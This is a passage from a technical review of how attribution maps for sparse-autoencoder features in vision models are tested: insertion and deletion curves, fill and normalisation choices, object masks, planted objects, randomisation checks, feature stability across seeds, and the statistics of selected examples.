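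A random patch can also be too weak a control, because even a cropped aircraft photograph contains sky and runway, and blurring clear sky removes almost nothing. A peak on any detailed part of the aircraft could therefore beat a random patch. Blurring a different part of the same aircraft with a similar amount of detail would be a harder control. It would test whether the feature depends on the windows or landing gear in particular, rather than on detail in general.

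The regions in this experiment come from the features' activations, so the experiment tests the peaks of activation maps, not any attribution method. The model is also a ConvNeXt, where a token's position is a better guide to its content than in a transformer. The results are encouraging for activation maps in a ConvNeXt, but they don't show that a transformer's activation maps are equally reliable.

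### Partly blank images

Insertion and deletion tests both, at some point, show the model images that are mostly fill. A model trained on complete photographs may respond strangely to these images, and the tests can't separate that response from the effect of losing evidence.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* uses insertion and deletion tests to compare a vision transformer with pruned copies, in which most of the weights are zero. The tests insert or delete 224 pixels at a time, use zeros for missing pixels, and record the probability of the predicted class on 2,000 images. The paper also runs the tests on every image with the pixels in random order.

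| Model | Insertion, map | Insertion, random | Deletion, map | Deletion, random | Insertion divided by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.599 | 0.394 | 0.216 | 0.394 | 0.770 |
| 70% pruned, then trained to imitate the original | 0.557 | 0.301 | 0.184 | 0.301 | 0.738 |
| 90% pruned, then retrained on labels | 0.354 | 0.093 | 0.084 | 0.093 | 0.577 |

On the deletion test, the maps for the model with 90% of its weights removed are barely better than chance. Their AUC is 0.084, while deleting pixels at random gives 0.093, because this model loses confidence whichever pixels are deleted. Without the random baseline, its maps would seem to be the best, since lower is better and the original model's AUC is 0.216.

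An SAE feature could be fragile in the same way. If its activation collapses whenever a fifth of the image turns grey, every map will get a low deletion AUC, including a random one. A random order also gets much of an ordinary score. For the unpruned model in the table, it reaches 0.394 on insertion, about two thirds of the map's 0.599.

The fill that replaces deleted patches can also add evidence. If a map marks a bird precisely, deleting its top patches leaves a rough bird-shaped hole, and a feature for bird outlines may stay active. The map would then get a poor deletion score because it is accurate. In models with high-norm background tokens, the fill might also change where the model stores information about the whole image. Those tokens tend to appear on patches that resemble their neighbours, and a half-blank image contains many such patches.

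### Maps scored by the operation that made them

An occlusion map scores each patch by how much the feature's activation drops when that patch is replaced with fill. A deletion test begins by replacing the top-ranked patch with fill and measuring the same drop. If both use the same fill, the occlusion map is certain to produce the largest possible drop at that first step, whatever the patch contains.

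In an extreme version of this problem, a search tries every remaining patch at each step and adds the one that raises the activation most. The resulting order would usually get an excellent insertion AUC. If the grey background happened to activate the feature together with some odd combination of patches, the search would find that combination, and the test would give it a high score because it uses the same grey background.

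KernelSHAP has a milder advantage, since it fits its scores to activations from images with hidden patches. Gradients and AttnLRP don't hide patches, so a good insertion score is more independent evidence for them. This makes AttnLRP's win over KernelSHAP in the test by Han and colleagues somewhat more impressive than it looks. However, KernelSHAP may have lost because it used too few samples. At the usual input size, a ViT-L/14 has 256 patches, and KernelSHAP needs many samples to estimate that many scores well. The papers don't state how many it used.

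Methods that learn a mask also share an operation with the test. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) train one network to choose which parts of an image to keep and another to classify what remains. They reward masks that preserve the prediction when noise covers the rest of the image, then evaluate the masks with insertion and deletion curves. Insertion measures much the same property that the training rewards, so a high insertion score partly shows that the training worked.

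An occlusion map directly measures what happens when grey replaces a single patch. A deletion test that also uses grey can't independently confirm the map, though sharing that operation doesn't make the map wrong. A test with a fill that the method never used would be more informative.

### Averages and normalisation

Suppose one map gets an AUC of 0.9 on 90 features and 0.3 on 10 others, while another map gets 0.8 on all 100. The first map has the higher average, 0.84, but fails on a tenth of the features. Those could easily be the non-localised features for which someone wanted an attribution map. Most features in Han and colleagues' hand count looked localised, so an average over a typical sample would mainly describe features for which a simple activation map often works.

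Sharma's averages conceal wide variation among the eight features. For the larger block, 22% of predictions change on average, but the figure ranges from 4% to 54%. For single patches, activation falls by 0.310 on average, but it falls by 0.832 for one landing gear feature, and without that feature the average would be 0.236. The experiment has 400 pairs of features and images but only eight features, so a new sample of features might give quite different averages. An uncertainty estimate should therefore resample features as well as images.

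Normalisation can change which result looks better. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, the 70% pruned model's maps beat a random order by 0.256 on insertion, compared with 0.205 for the original model's. But dividing the insertion AUC from the same curves by the model's confidence on the full image gives the pruned model a lower score than the original (0.738 against 0.770). This example compares models, but normalisation can also reverse a comparison between attribution methods.

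Suppose a feature has a full activation of 10 on one image and 1 on another. The first map has AUCs of 0.8 and 0.4 on the two images, and the second has 0.7 and 0.9. If each image counts equally, the second map wins by 0.8 to 0.6. If we average the areas in units of activation instead, the first map wins by 4.2 to 3.95, because the first image counts ten times as much as the second.

The choice of normalization matters for SAE features because their activations vary widely. Dividing by the full activation keeps a few strongly activating images from dominating the result, but it gives unstable scores when the full activation is close to zero. Leaving out weakly active images solves that problem, but then the map is tested only where the feature is strong. Any of these choices can be reasonable if researchers make it before they see which map scores best.

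### Different tests prefer different maps

*Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* describes a method that uses SAE features to adjust heatmaps for class scores. A setting called the gate base controls how strongly it adjusts them. The table shows the effect of this setting on three scores for ImageNet validation images:

| Score | Gate base 2 | Gate base 5 | Gate base 10 | Gate base 20 |
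|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaCo (higher is better) | 0.340 | 0.384 | 0.409 | 0.426 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.321 | 0.352 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Pixel flipping (lower is better) | 8.149 | 8.139 | 8.305 | 8.515 |

Raising the gate base from 5 to 20 improves SaCo from 0.384 to 0.426 but worsens pixel flipping from 8.139 to 8.515, so which of the two values looks better depends on the metric.

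The scores can disagree because they measure different properties. Pixel flipping is a deletion test, so it depends only on the order of the pixels. Faithfulness correlation also uses the sizes of the attribution scores. It removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the sets with the highest total attribution cause the largest drops. SaCo compares groups of pixels and penalises a map when a group with higher attribution has a smaller effect than one with lower attribution. The penalty grows with the gap in attribution between the groups. A stronger gate can make the sizes of the attribution scores more accurate while putting some pixels in a worse order.

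Integrated Gradients shows a similar contrast in the paper by Kim and colleagues. It did best in their insertion and deletion test on ResNet50 concepts. In a separate test on 752 images with the same architecture, they set 200 random pixels to zero at a time and correlated the drop in the class score with the pixels' total attribution. The correlation for Integrated Gradients was −0.016, essentially zero. The two results are compatible because the first test evaluated attributions of a concept to earlier concepts, while the second evaluated attributions of a class to pixels. Also, 200 pixels are only 0.4% of a 224 × 224 image, so the drops may have been mostly noise. Still, the results show that a method's success in one test is a poor guide to its success in another, even within the same paper.

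### Controls and their limits

The control that needs the least compute is a random patch order for the same feature and image, averaged over several draws. Subtracting its AUC from the map's accounts for fragile features and for features that recover as soon as any of several patches appears. But beating this control is weak evidence that a map is right, because a map that always marks the main object would probably beat it too. Random orders also reveal scattered patches, while most attribution maps reveal connected areas, which the model may process better regardless of what they contain.

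Two harder controls would address these weaknesses. The first shifts the map to another part of the image, which keeps its connected shape but changes what it marks. The second uses the map of a different feature active on the same image, which tests whether the ranking is specific to the feature. If the map for "Human Face" restores the "Frown Face" feature as quickly as the map for "Frown Face" does, the "Frown Face" map marks the face but nothing particular to the frown.

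Each control needs its own runs of the model. With 256 patches inserted one at a time, testing five orders on 50 images for each of 100 features takes 6.4 million runs. Occlusion can reuse its runs for every feature, but an insertion test can't, because the patch ranking differs between features. Inserting 16 patches at a time would cut the total to 400,000 but give a coarser curve.

Grey, blur and noise fills distort an image in different ways, so a map that scores best with all three is unlikely to do so because of a single artefact. Formby and colleagues replace hidden regions with noise that matches the mean and standard deviation of the image's pixels, because they think plain occlusion departs too far from normal images. But noise also looks unnatural, and all of these fills could fail together. Generated content looks more realistic, but a generator might fill the gap with another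 yellow flower and leave the feature's evidence in place. If the best map changes with the fill, there is no neutral fill to settle which map is best.

Retraining deals with unfamiliar images more directly. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), an older test for maps of class scores, removes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the altered images and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model has seen filled-in pixels during training, a drop in accuracy is more likely to reflect missing information. Formby and colleagues use a related idea when they train their classifier on both masked and complete images.

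Retraining the vision model changes the SAE feature being explained. The new model has different activations and needs a new SAE, whose dictionary may have no counterpart to feature 6824. Even if a similar feature appears, it may rely on whatever evidence remained after the removal. If spilled pills were removed from the training images, for example, a new "Despair" feature might depend entirely on frowning faces. Its activation would show that such a feature can depend on faces, but not whether the original feature depended on the pills.

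## Can an attribution map be checked against a known answer?

Insertion and deletion tests score a map by how the feature responds to partly blank images, and a strange response can make the score misleading. Comparing the map with a reference that predates it avoids this problem. Object outlines are the usual reference because several large image collections already include them.

### Object masks as a reference

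A person or a segmentation model outlines an object, and the pixels or patches inside the outline form its mask $M$. To compare an attribution map with the mask, researchers take the set $T$ of patches whose attribution exceeds a threshold and compute the intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap T|}{|M \cup T|}.$$

Suppose the object's mask covers 20 patches. A map that marks 25 patches, 15 of them on the object, has an IoU of 15/30 = 0.5. A map that marks only 10 patches, all on the object, also has an IoU of 10/20 = 0.5. The IoU is the same even though the first map includes 10 patches outside the object and the second covers only half of it.

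The pointing game, which needs no threshold, checks whether the map's highest point falls on the object. The score is the share of images where it does. *Respect the model* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2024) widens the target by 15 pixels on each side so that coarse and fine maps can be compared fairly. The margin also makes chance hits more likely. A 60 × 60 object covers 7% of a 224 × 224 image, but with the margin the target covers about 16%.

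They also report attribution localisation, the share of a map's positive attribution that lies on the object. A map that spread its attribution evenly would score the fraction of the image that the object fills. So a score of 0.4 is no better than an even spread if the object fills 40% of the image, but much better if it fills 5%.

### A "boat" feature that depends on water

Suppose someone names a feature "boat" because it fires on pictures of boats, but it actually depends on 30 patches of water around the hull. A correct attribution map would mark the water and have an IoU of 0 with the boat's mask, while a wrong map that marked the hull exactly would have an IoU of 1. The pointing game could count the correct map as a hit, but only because the map's peak lay on water within 15 pixels of the hull.

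A mask score therefore tests whether a map matches a human concept. To use it to test whether the map found the region that drives the feature, we must first show by intervention that the feature depends on the object. A low score can still be useful. If hiding the water switches off a "boat" feature and hiding the boat doesn't, a map that misses the boat mask is correct and the feature needs a different name.

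For most SAE features, it isn't clear which mask to use, because the features weren't trained to detect labelled objects. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tried to name features using COCO, a collection of photographs with everyday objects outlined. Li gave a feature a category's name if that category's masks covered at least half of the feature's total activation over patches. Only 3 to 65 of 640 sampled features qualified, depending on the model and layer. For the median feature, the best category covered 8% to 10% of the activation.

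Li's rule relies on where a feature fires, so it would miss a feature that depends on a dog but fires on the grass. Even so, the result suggests that object masks can serve as a reference for only a small minority of features. Li suggests that annotations of parts and textures would help.

### Good localisation without good fidelity

Mask scores and intervention scores can rank the same methods differently. Han and colleagues compared attribution methods on 752 ImageNet photographs with object masks (ImageNet-S50), and Kim and colleagues reprint the results. The maps explain the class predictions of two convolutional networks, not SAE features. The table gives some of the results for ResNet50, where fidelity is the pixel-removal correlation described in the previous section.

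| Method | Pointing game | Attribution localisation | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.654 | 0.370 | 0.063 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.871 | 0.498 | 0.022 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.888 | 0.396 | −0.002 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.759 | 0.382 | −0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.946 | 0.424 | 0.128 |
| SRD, 28 × 28 map | 0.952 | 0.579 | 0.142 |
| SRD, full-size map | 0.953 | 0.576 | 0.082 |

Guided backpropagation passes back only positive signals, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image. Both beat the plain gradient on the two mask scores, which compare the map with the object, but do worse on fidelity, which is tested by altering pixels. SmoothGrad's fidelity is slightly negative. On the other network, VGG16, SmoothGrad also beats the plain gradient in the pointing game (0.845 against 0.793) but loses on fidelity (−0.005 against 0.093).

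Kim and colleagues use the SRD method for convolutional networks. Its full-size maps score highest in the pointing game on ResNet50, but they have lower fidelity than every version of Grad-CAM in the comparison.

The pointing game and fidelity do partly agree. Their rank correlation is about 0.7 over all 17 rows of the full comparison for ResNet50, though much of this comes from coarse maps, which do well on both. The fidelity scores are small and probably noisy, as the previous section explained, so a low score doesn't prove that a map is wrong. But the table does show that a method can get much better at finding the object without getting better at predicting what happens when pixels change.

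### Intersection over union for text explanations

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use IoU to score written descriptions of SAE features. They study the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two models that accept both images and text, and obtain the descriptions in three ways:

- **Top images:** the language model sees the five images that most activate the feature, with the active patches marked, and describes what they share.
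- **Steering:** the language model sees a blank white image while the feature's direction is added at every position in the vision encoder, and describes what it "sees".
- **Both:** the language model sees the top images while the feature's direction is added.

The segmentation model SAM 2 outlines whatever a description names in five test images that strongly activate the feature. The description's score is the average IoU between these outlines and the patches where the feature's activation is above zero. On a middle layer of Gemma 3, descriptions based on steering and those based on top images each scored 0.211, and those that combined the two scored 0.216.

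This score measures whether a description fits the place where a feature fires, and it doesn't use an attribution map. For example, the "Despair" feature can fire on the floor because of spilled pills. The description "bare floor" could then get a high IoU and "spilled pills" an IoU of zero, although "spilled pills" better explains what makes the feature fire.

Even for the question it does address, the score separates good descriptions from bad ones weakly. The supplement to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* repeats the steering experiment on 1,000 features with the wrong directions:

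| Direction added to the blank image | IoU | AUROC | Mean activation on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's own | 0.204 | 0.691 | 0.353 |
| A random direction of equal length | 0.149 | 0.439 | 0.008 |
| Another feature's direction | 0.138 | 0.448 | 0.008 |

Descriptions of random directions score 73% of the IoU that descriptions of real directions do. One reason may be that any description of an animal overlaps with the main subject of many ImageNet photographs. The largest Gemma 3 model described a bird in flight when given the blank image with no direction added. The gap between real and random directions is only 0.055, so the 0.005 difference between description methods is hard to interpret without knowing how much the scores vary.

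The last two columns come from a test that changes the input. An image generator draws pictures from the description, and the test measures how strongly the SAE feature activates on them. AUROC is the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a randomly chosen photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. The wrong directions clearly fail on these measures. Which method is best can also depend on the kind of score. At a later layer of Gemma 3, steering had the highest IoU (0.204, against 0.194 for top images with all but the active patches covered), but a lower AUROC (0.773 against 0.782).

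Ferrando and colleagues also looked at the 300 features whose IoU differed most between steering and top images. For 125 of them in Gemma 3, steering gave a description of background, but the language model described an animal when shown the top images with a heatmap overlaid. This happened for 23 features when the images showed only the active patches. They call this pattern contextual bias. For example, the language model described a feature for branches as a bird on a branch.

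This reading is plausible because steering also gave independent evidence for the background. But a high IoU doesn't prove it. A feature that fires on branches only when a bird sits on them would also overlap with the branches, and a correct description of that feature would include the bird.

### Planting the evidence

A generated picture of a boat will usually contain water, so a strong activation doesn't show which of the two the feature responds to. In a planted test, someone records the feature's activation on a background, pastes in an object and records the activation again. Every other pixel stays the same, so the pasted pixels must have caused any change.

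If pasting an object into an image raises a feature's activation from 1 to 9, the object accounts for 8 of the 9, and a good attribution map should mark it. If the object moves, the map's peak should move too. A second object that leaves the activation unchanged is a useful decoy. A map that marks it has produced a false positive, which would expose a method that highlights whatever stands out. The comparison should use a stated target, such as the maximum over tokens, because the feature may fire at a different token after the paste.

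*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) introduced a benchmark of this kind, BAM, for maps of class predictions. According to the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), BAM's creators cut objects of ten classes out of COCO photographs and pasted them into ten classes of scene, which gave about 100,000 images. They chose scenes that contained none of the ten kinds of object.

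BAM compares attributions between two models, or between two images for one model, where the known answer is which should give an object more weight. The design of the training determines that answer. For example, a network trained to name scenes has less reason to use a pasted dog than one trained to name objects. If a map gives the dog at least as much credit in the scene network as in the object network, it is a false positive. Yang found that some widely used methods were more likely than others to produce such errors.

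Applying this to SAE features takes an extra step because, unlike a classifier's classes, they have no training labels to indicate what ought to matter. The evaluator has to show that the object activates the feature by pasting it onto enough backgrounds to rule out a coincidence.

The main weakness is that a pasted object has hard edges, the wrong lighting and often the wrong size, and a feature may respond to those edges. Pasting in a plain patch of the same shape would help detect this. The objects in BAM are also large, between a third and a half of the scene. A random point would land on the object in 11% to 25% of images if those fractions refer to width and height, or in a third to a half of images if they refer to area.

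Context causes a deeper problem. Suppose the boat feature has these activations:

| | Boat pasted in | No boat |
|---|---|---|
| Sea | 8 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 |

Adding the boat to the sea raises the activation from 1 to 8, so the boat would be the correct answer in a planted test. But replacing the sea with a kitchen lowers the activation from 8 to 0, so the water is necessary too. A map that divides the credit between boat and water would be reasonable, but it would score lower on the test. The interaction formula for Shapley values gives 8 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 7, so almost all of the activation depends on both being present.

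If the backgrounds were all kitchens, the boat would never activate the feature, and researchers would drop that feature from the test. The remaining features would be those that respond to an object in any setting, which are probably the easiest to map. A high score on a planted test is evidence about such features, but much weaker evidence about features like "Despair" or "Three".

### Randomising the model

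A simpler test with a known answer is to replace the model's weights with random numbers. The attribution map should change, because it is meant to describe how a particular model computed an activation. If the map looks the same, it can't have depended much on what the model learned.

Adebayo and colleagues made this check standard for class predictions in 2018, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised an image classifier layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the maps. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed much the same when the upper layers were random. This fits guided backpropagation's results on ImageNet-S50, where it located objects well but scored poorly on fidelity. A method that traces outlines in the image can score well against object masks without explaining the prediction.

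Binder and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that passing the randomisation check proves little, because a map of pure noise passes easily if it changes with the weights. They also showed that strongly active channels tend to keep a large influence when only the layers above them are randomised, so even a good map may change less than expected. The check is best used to reject methods, and ranking them by how much their maps change means little.

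An SAE feature allows a more precise version of this test, because its map should depend on some weights and not on others. Randomising the layers below the SAE, or the feature's row of the encoder, should change the map, but randomising the layers above the SAE should not change it at all. If it does, the map explains something other than the feature.

A random encoder row may give an activation of zero, which makes gradient and relevance maps blank. A blank map counts as a change but is not evidence about the method, so the comparison is fairer with random rows that activate on the image.

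### Randomising the SAE

Randomisation can also test whether the feature itself means anything, as distinct from whether its map is right. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Text explanations of the features received automatic scores similar to those for SAEs on trained models. A network that has learned nothing can therefore produce features with convincing examples. The same could easily happen with vision models, since even a random network preserves some of the colour and texture of each image patch.

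Li randomised the SAE instead of the vision model. In these control SAEs, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and only the encoder and biases were trained. The table shows how much of the variation in the tokens each kind of SAE recovered and how many features it used per token.

| Model and layer | Trained SAE | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 89.5%, 552 features | 81.5%, 1,177 features |
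| SigLIP, layer 11 | 90.4%, 223 features | 86.0%, 929 features |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE | 95.5%, 76 features | 89.3%, 389 features |

SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from images and captions. In all three settings, random directions recover most of the variation but need two to five times as many features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found directions the model uses.

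Each of those features activates on real images, so any attribution method will produce a map for it, and that map may be correct. If a feature with a random direction happens to fire on yellow flowers, a map that marks the flowers is correct and should do well on an insertion test. But a correct map doesn't show that the feature is meaningful, so that requires other evidence.

### Does the feature exist in another SAE?

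One source of evidence is whether the feature reappears in a retrained SAE. SAEs trained on the same tokens learn different features if they start from different random seeds. Earlier work paired features from two SAEs by how similar their decoder directions are. Li asked whether removing a feature has the same effect on the vision model as removing its partner.

In each of the three settings above, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 features from each and paired every one with its match in the other four, which gives 2,560 pairs. For each pair, the test has three steps:

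1. Subtract what the first feature adds to every token at the chosen layer, run the rest of the encoder and record the change in its output, $\delta$.
2. Do the same on the same images with the matched feature from the other SAE, and call the change $\delta'$.
3. Compute the error, summed over the images:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert \delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert \delta\rVert^2}.$$

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. If the second change has the same direction as the first but half its size, the error is exactly 0.25.

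| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Features that pass with all four other SAEs, of 640 | 50 (8%) | 211 (33%) | 368 (58%) |
| Pairs with a random-direction SAE that pass, of 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the pairs with random-direction SAEs passed, and neither did any of the 4,608 pairs that Li made by shuffling the matches between trained features. So not just any pair of features would pass. But even in the best setting, about four in ten sampled features failed with at least one of the other SAEs.

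Changing the cut-off of 0.25 wouldn't remove the problem. With a cut-off of 0.5, the pass rate at DINOv2 layer 6 rises only from 12% to 16%. Most of the failures also weren't caused by the second SAE splitting one feature into several. When Li replaced the single match with a weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE, the number of passes at that layer rose only from 304 to 345.

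Features with nearly the same direction can fail because they fire at different places. If $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ the cosine between their activations over all image tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall activation strengths, the error at the edited layer is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho .$$

With equal strengths and a direction cosine of 0.98, an activation cosine of 0.8 gives an error of about 0.43, well above 0.25. This layer error predicted the outcome correctly for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. This is the most relevant part of the study for attribution, because two features that fire at different tokens give an attribution method different target activations to explain. A map for one feature can't be assumed to hold for the other, even if their directions are nearly identical.

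Li compared changes in the encoder's output, not attribution maps, so the pass rates don't measure how often maps agree across seeds. A direct test would compute maps for both features in a pair with the same method on the same images. Features that agree on ordinary photographs could still respond differently when part of the image is hidden, and their gradients could differ because their encoder rows differ.

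The pass rates also come from small SAEs that Li trained on 4,000 images, with five seeds in each setting. More training data might make features more stable, but a larger dictionary might make them less stable. At DINOv2 layer 11, 70% of pairs passed with 3,072 features and 41% with 6,144, and PatchSAE has 49,152 features.

A good attribution map from a single SAE can support the claim that one of that SAE's features depends on the pills, but it can't establish the larger claim that the vision model has a feature for despair that depends on pills. Han and colleagues trained one SAE per layer in their 2025 study, so their evidence about "Despair" and "Three" supports only claims about those SAEs. Training a few more SAEs, finding the matching features, and repeating both the ablation and the attribution map would show whether the larger claim holds.

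## What do selected examples show, and what should be reported with them?

Much of the published evidence for attribution maps of SAE features consists of figures with a few pictures each. Even if the maps look right, readers can't tell from the pictures alone whether the method usually works, because that also depends on how the researchers chose them.

### What six good pictures are worth

Suppose a method gives a correct map in only 20% of cases, and a researcher tries it on 100 feature-image pairs. The researcher can expect about 20 correct maps. The chance of getting fewer than six is about 1 in 54,000, so there will almost surely be enough correct maps to fill a six-panel figure.

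| Share of cases in which the method works | Chance of at least six correct maps in 100 tries | Chance that six randomly drawn maps are all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38% | 1 in 64 million |
| 10% | 94% | 1 in a million |
| 20% | 99.998% | 1 in 15,625 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 1 in 64 |
| 90% | almost 100% | 53% |

Six correct maps from a random draw would be strong evidence for a method, because a method that works 90% of the time is about 8,300 times as likely to produce them as one that works 20% of the time. If the researcher picked the six from 100 maps, both methods would almost always produce enough correct ones, so the figure gives no reason to prefer either.

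A large dictionary makes good examples easier to find. PatchSAE has 49,152 features, so a method that worked on one feature in a thousand would still produce about 49 successes to choose from.

Random successes do limit the failure rate, though less tightly than many readers would guess. If ten randomly drawn maps are all correct, the highest failure rate $f$ that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies

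$$(1-f)^{10} = 0.05, \qquad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26 .$$

A method that fails in a quarter of cases could therefore still succeed on ten examples out of ten. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 5% takes 59 successes with no failures, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. Ten successes that were chosen rather than randomly sampled don't bound the failure rate.

### Filters that are harder to notice

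A researcher can avoid picking favourites and still end up with a flattering sample.

Most galleries show only the images that activate a feature most. If a feature fires on 20,000 images, its top nine are 0.045% of them. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a research group, found that text explanations of language-model features were too narrow when based only on the top examples. Across the whole range of activations, they did worse than explanations based on examples from that range. Scores also tended to be lower for weak activations. Attribution maps may not have the same problem, but a gallery of top images can't show whether they do.

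Galleries also tend to leave out features without an obvious name, because a person can judge a map by eye only if they have some idea of what it should mark. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* gives examples of features that would be hard to put in a gallery, such as the space between two objects or a vanishing point. Suppose 60% of features are readable, and maps are correct for 90% of those but only 50% of the rest. The success rate in a gallery of readable features would be about 90%, while the rate across all features would be 74%.

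The way a heatmap is coloured can also hide failures. Software often scales each map's colours from its lowest score to its highest. A map with scores between 0.01 and 0.02 then looks as vivid as one with scores between 0 and 9, although the first map's scores barely differ between regions.

Laying the heatmap over the image causes a related problem, because differences between images can look like differences between heatmaps. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) found this in maps of class predictions in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained models to sort defects into nine classes using wafer maps, which show where chips on a silicon wafer passed or failed testing. When laid over the wafer maps, the Grad-CAM heatmaps for one convolutional network, a ResNet18, seemed to vary with the type of defect. Most of that variation came from the wafer maps showing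 through, and without them, nearly the same blob appeared in the upper left corner for all nine classes.

Finally, researchers may choose the measure after they have seen the maps. If two methods are equally good and a team compares them on five independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false difference, the chance of at least one false difference is 23%. Real measures overlap, which lowers that figure, but researchers can also vary the fill, the threshold and the normalisation. In the wafer study, the fill alone changed the winner of the deletion test:

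| Model and map | Deletion AUC, zero fill | Deletion AUC, blur fill |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Lower scores are better. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the class token. Swin is a transformer that keeps a spatial grid. With zeros as the fill, the ViT's maps score best by a wide margin. With blur, the ResNet18 maps score best and the ViT's maps rank third of four. Jia and colleagues prefer zeros because they represent background in a wafer map, but they publish both columns. If they had published only the better-looking column, readers could not have known that the ranking depends on the fill.

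### When an example is enough

In May 2024, Anthropic published SAE features from one of its large language models. Critics accepted that the work was useful science, but objected that it relied on illustrative, cherry-picked examples and did not show that SAEs beat existing methods at practical tasks. They worried about generalizing from some striking features to claims about what SAEs find in large models.

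In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), Olah and Jermyn argue that young sciences are often qualitative and become quantitative as they mature. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result that led only much later to tools such as counting white blood cells in cancer research. Spectral lines had a similar history before Bohr connected them with electron orbitals. On this view, examples show that something exists and suggest what to measure next, and demanding failure rates too early could stifle the search.

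A selected example can support a claim of existence. However it was found, a single well-tested case can show that an SAE feature sometimes fires away from the evidence it depends on, which refutes the claim that activation maps always mark the cause. The "Despair" feature from Han and colleagues could be such a case if an intervention confirmed that it depends on the pills and not on the floor where it fires.

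The critics are right that chosen examples, however many there are, can't support claims about frequency or reliability. "This method finds what drives SAE features" and "attribution maps are more faithful than activation maps" are both claims about what usually happens. The comparison with cells also has a limit. A sceptic could put almost any plant tissue under the microscope and find cells, but a reader of a gallery can't check other examples unless the researchers release the model, the SAE and the code.

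Even a claim that a method works for at least one feature needs a test on new images if the example came from a large search. Suppose a useless method marks regions at random and hits the object named in a feature's label on 30% of images. The chance of nine hits in nine images is $0.3^9$, or about 1 in 51,000. Among 49,152 features, we would still expect about one to get nine hits by luck. Testing the method on nine new images for that feature would almost certainly show that the first result was luck.

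### Ratings that come with a denominator

Some work on vision SAEs reports how many features the researchers examined. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP's summary vectors for 1.4 million ImageNet images. To preview a feature, Daujotas added it at high strength to the vector of a standard template picture and had an image generator draw the result, called an icon. A human reviewer rated 200 randomly sampled icons and judged that 88% clearly displayed the feature's effect. A language model also labeled the features, and the reviewer rated 63% of 200 randomly sampled labels good or great.

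With samples of 200, the 95% intervals are about 83% to 92% for the icons and 56% to 69% for the labels. These intervals are far more informative than a page of good icons. Daujotas also describes the failures. Some icons hardly differed from the template, and those features tended to represent things like text or compression artefacts. Readers can also draw their own sample from the public library of more than 50,000 features.

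The post doesn't describe a second rater or a test of whether the reviewer would reject wrong icons and labels. Only about 58,000 of the 163,840 features ever activated. If 88% of those have clear icons, that is about 31% of the whole dictionary. Leaving out features that never activate is reasonable, but readers need to know which total the percentage refers to.

An icon shows how a generated picture changes when someone turns the feature up, and a label describes what the feature's images share. Neither rating tests image regions, so a feature could pass both even if every attribution map for it were wrong.

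The largest set of human judgements comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. Its researchers annotated 200 features in each layer of three vision transformers, about 6,600 in all, and sorted them into categories such as line, colour, texture and object. They labelled features that respond to several unrelated things "polysemantic" and features with no visible pattern "uninterpretable". Both kinds are included in the total, whereas a gallery of selected examples would leave them out.

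The description of the annotation gives no rule for choosing the 200 features. The researchers refined the labels by repeatedly checking one another's work, which probably improved them. But the agreed labels don't show how often the researchers disagreed at first, and the description gives no figure for this.

A separate test in the same study has a stronger design. The researchers drew 640 visualisations per layer at random from SAE features and raw neurons, and rated each without knowing which kind it was. "Yes, interpretable" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. Sixteen students with no expertise also took part. Both groups found the features more interpretable than the neurons in every layer, and scores were generally higher in early and late layers than in middle ones.

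Blind rating matters here because the researchers had an obvious reason to hope that the features would score well. Even with blind rating, an average score of 0.5 could mean that every item was a "maybe" or that half were clear and half were uninterpretable. Many early-layer features looked uninterpretable when people saw whole images but made sense once the display showed the most active patches. A rate of "interpretable features" therefore applies only to the display used, which here is based on the strongest activations. The rate measures whether people see a pattern, not whether an attribution map correctly shows what drives the feature.

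### From a count to an interval

The hand count by Han and colleagues, about 14 non-localised features out of 100 in one layer, at least has a denominator. For a share $\hat p$ from a random sample of $n$, a standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

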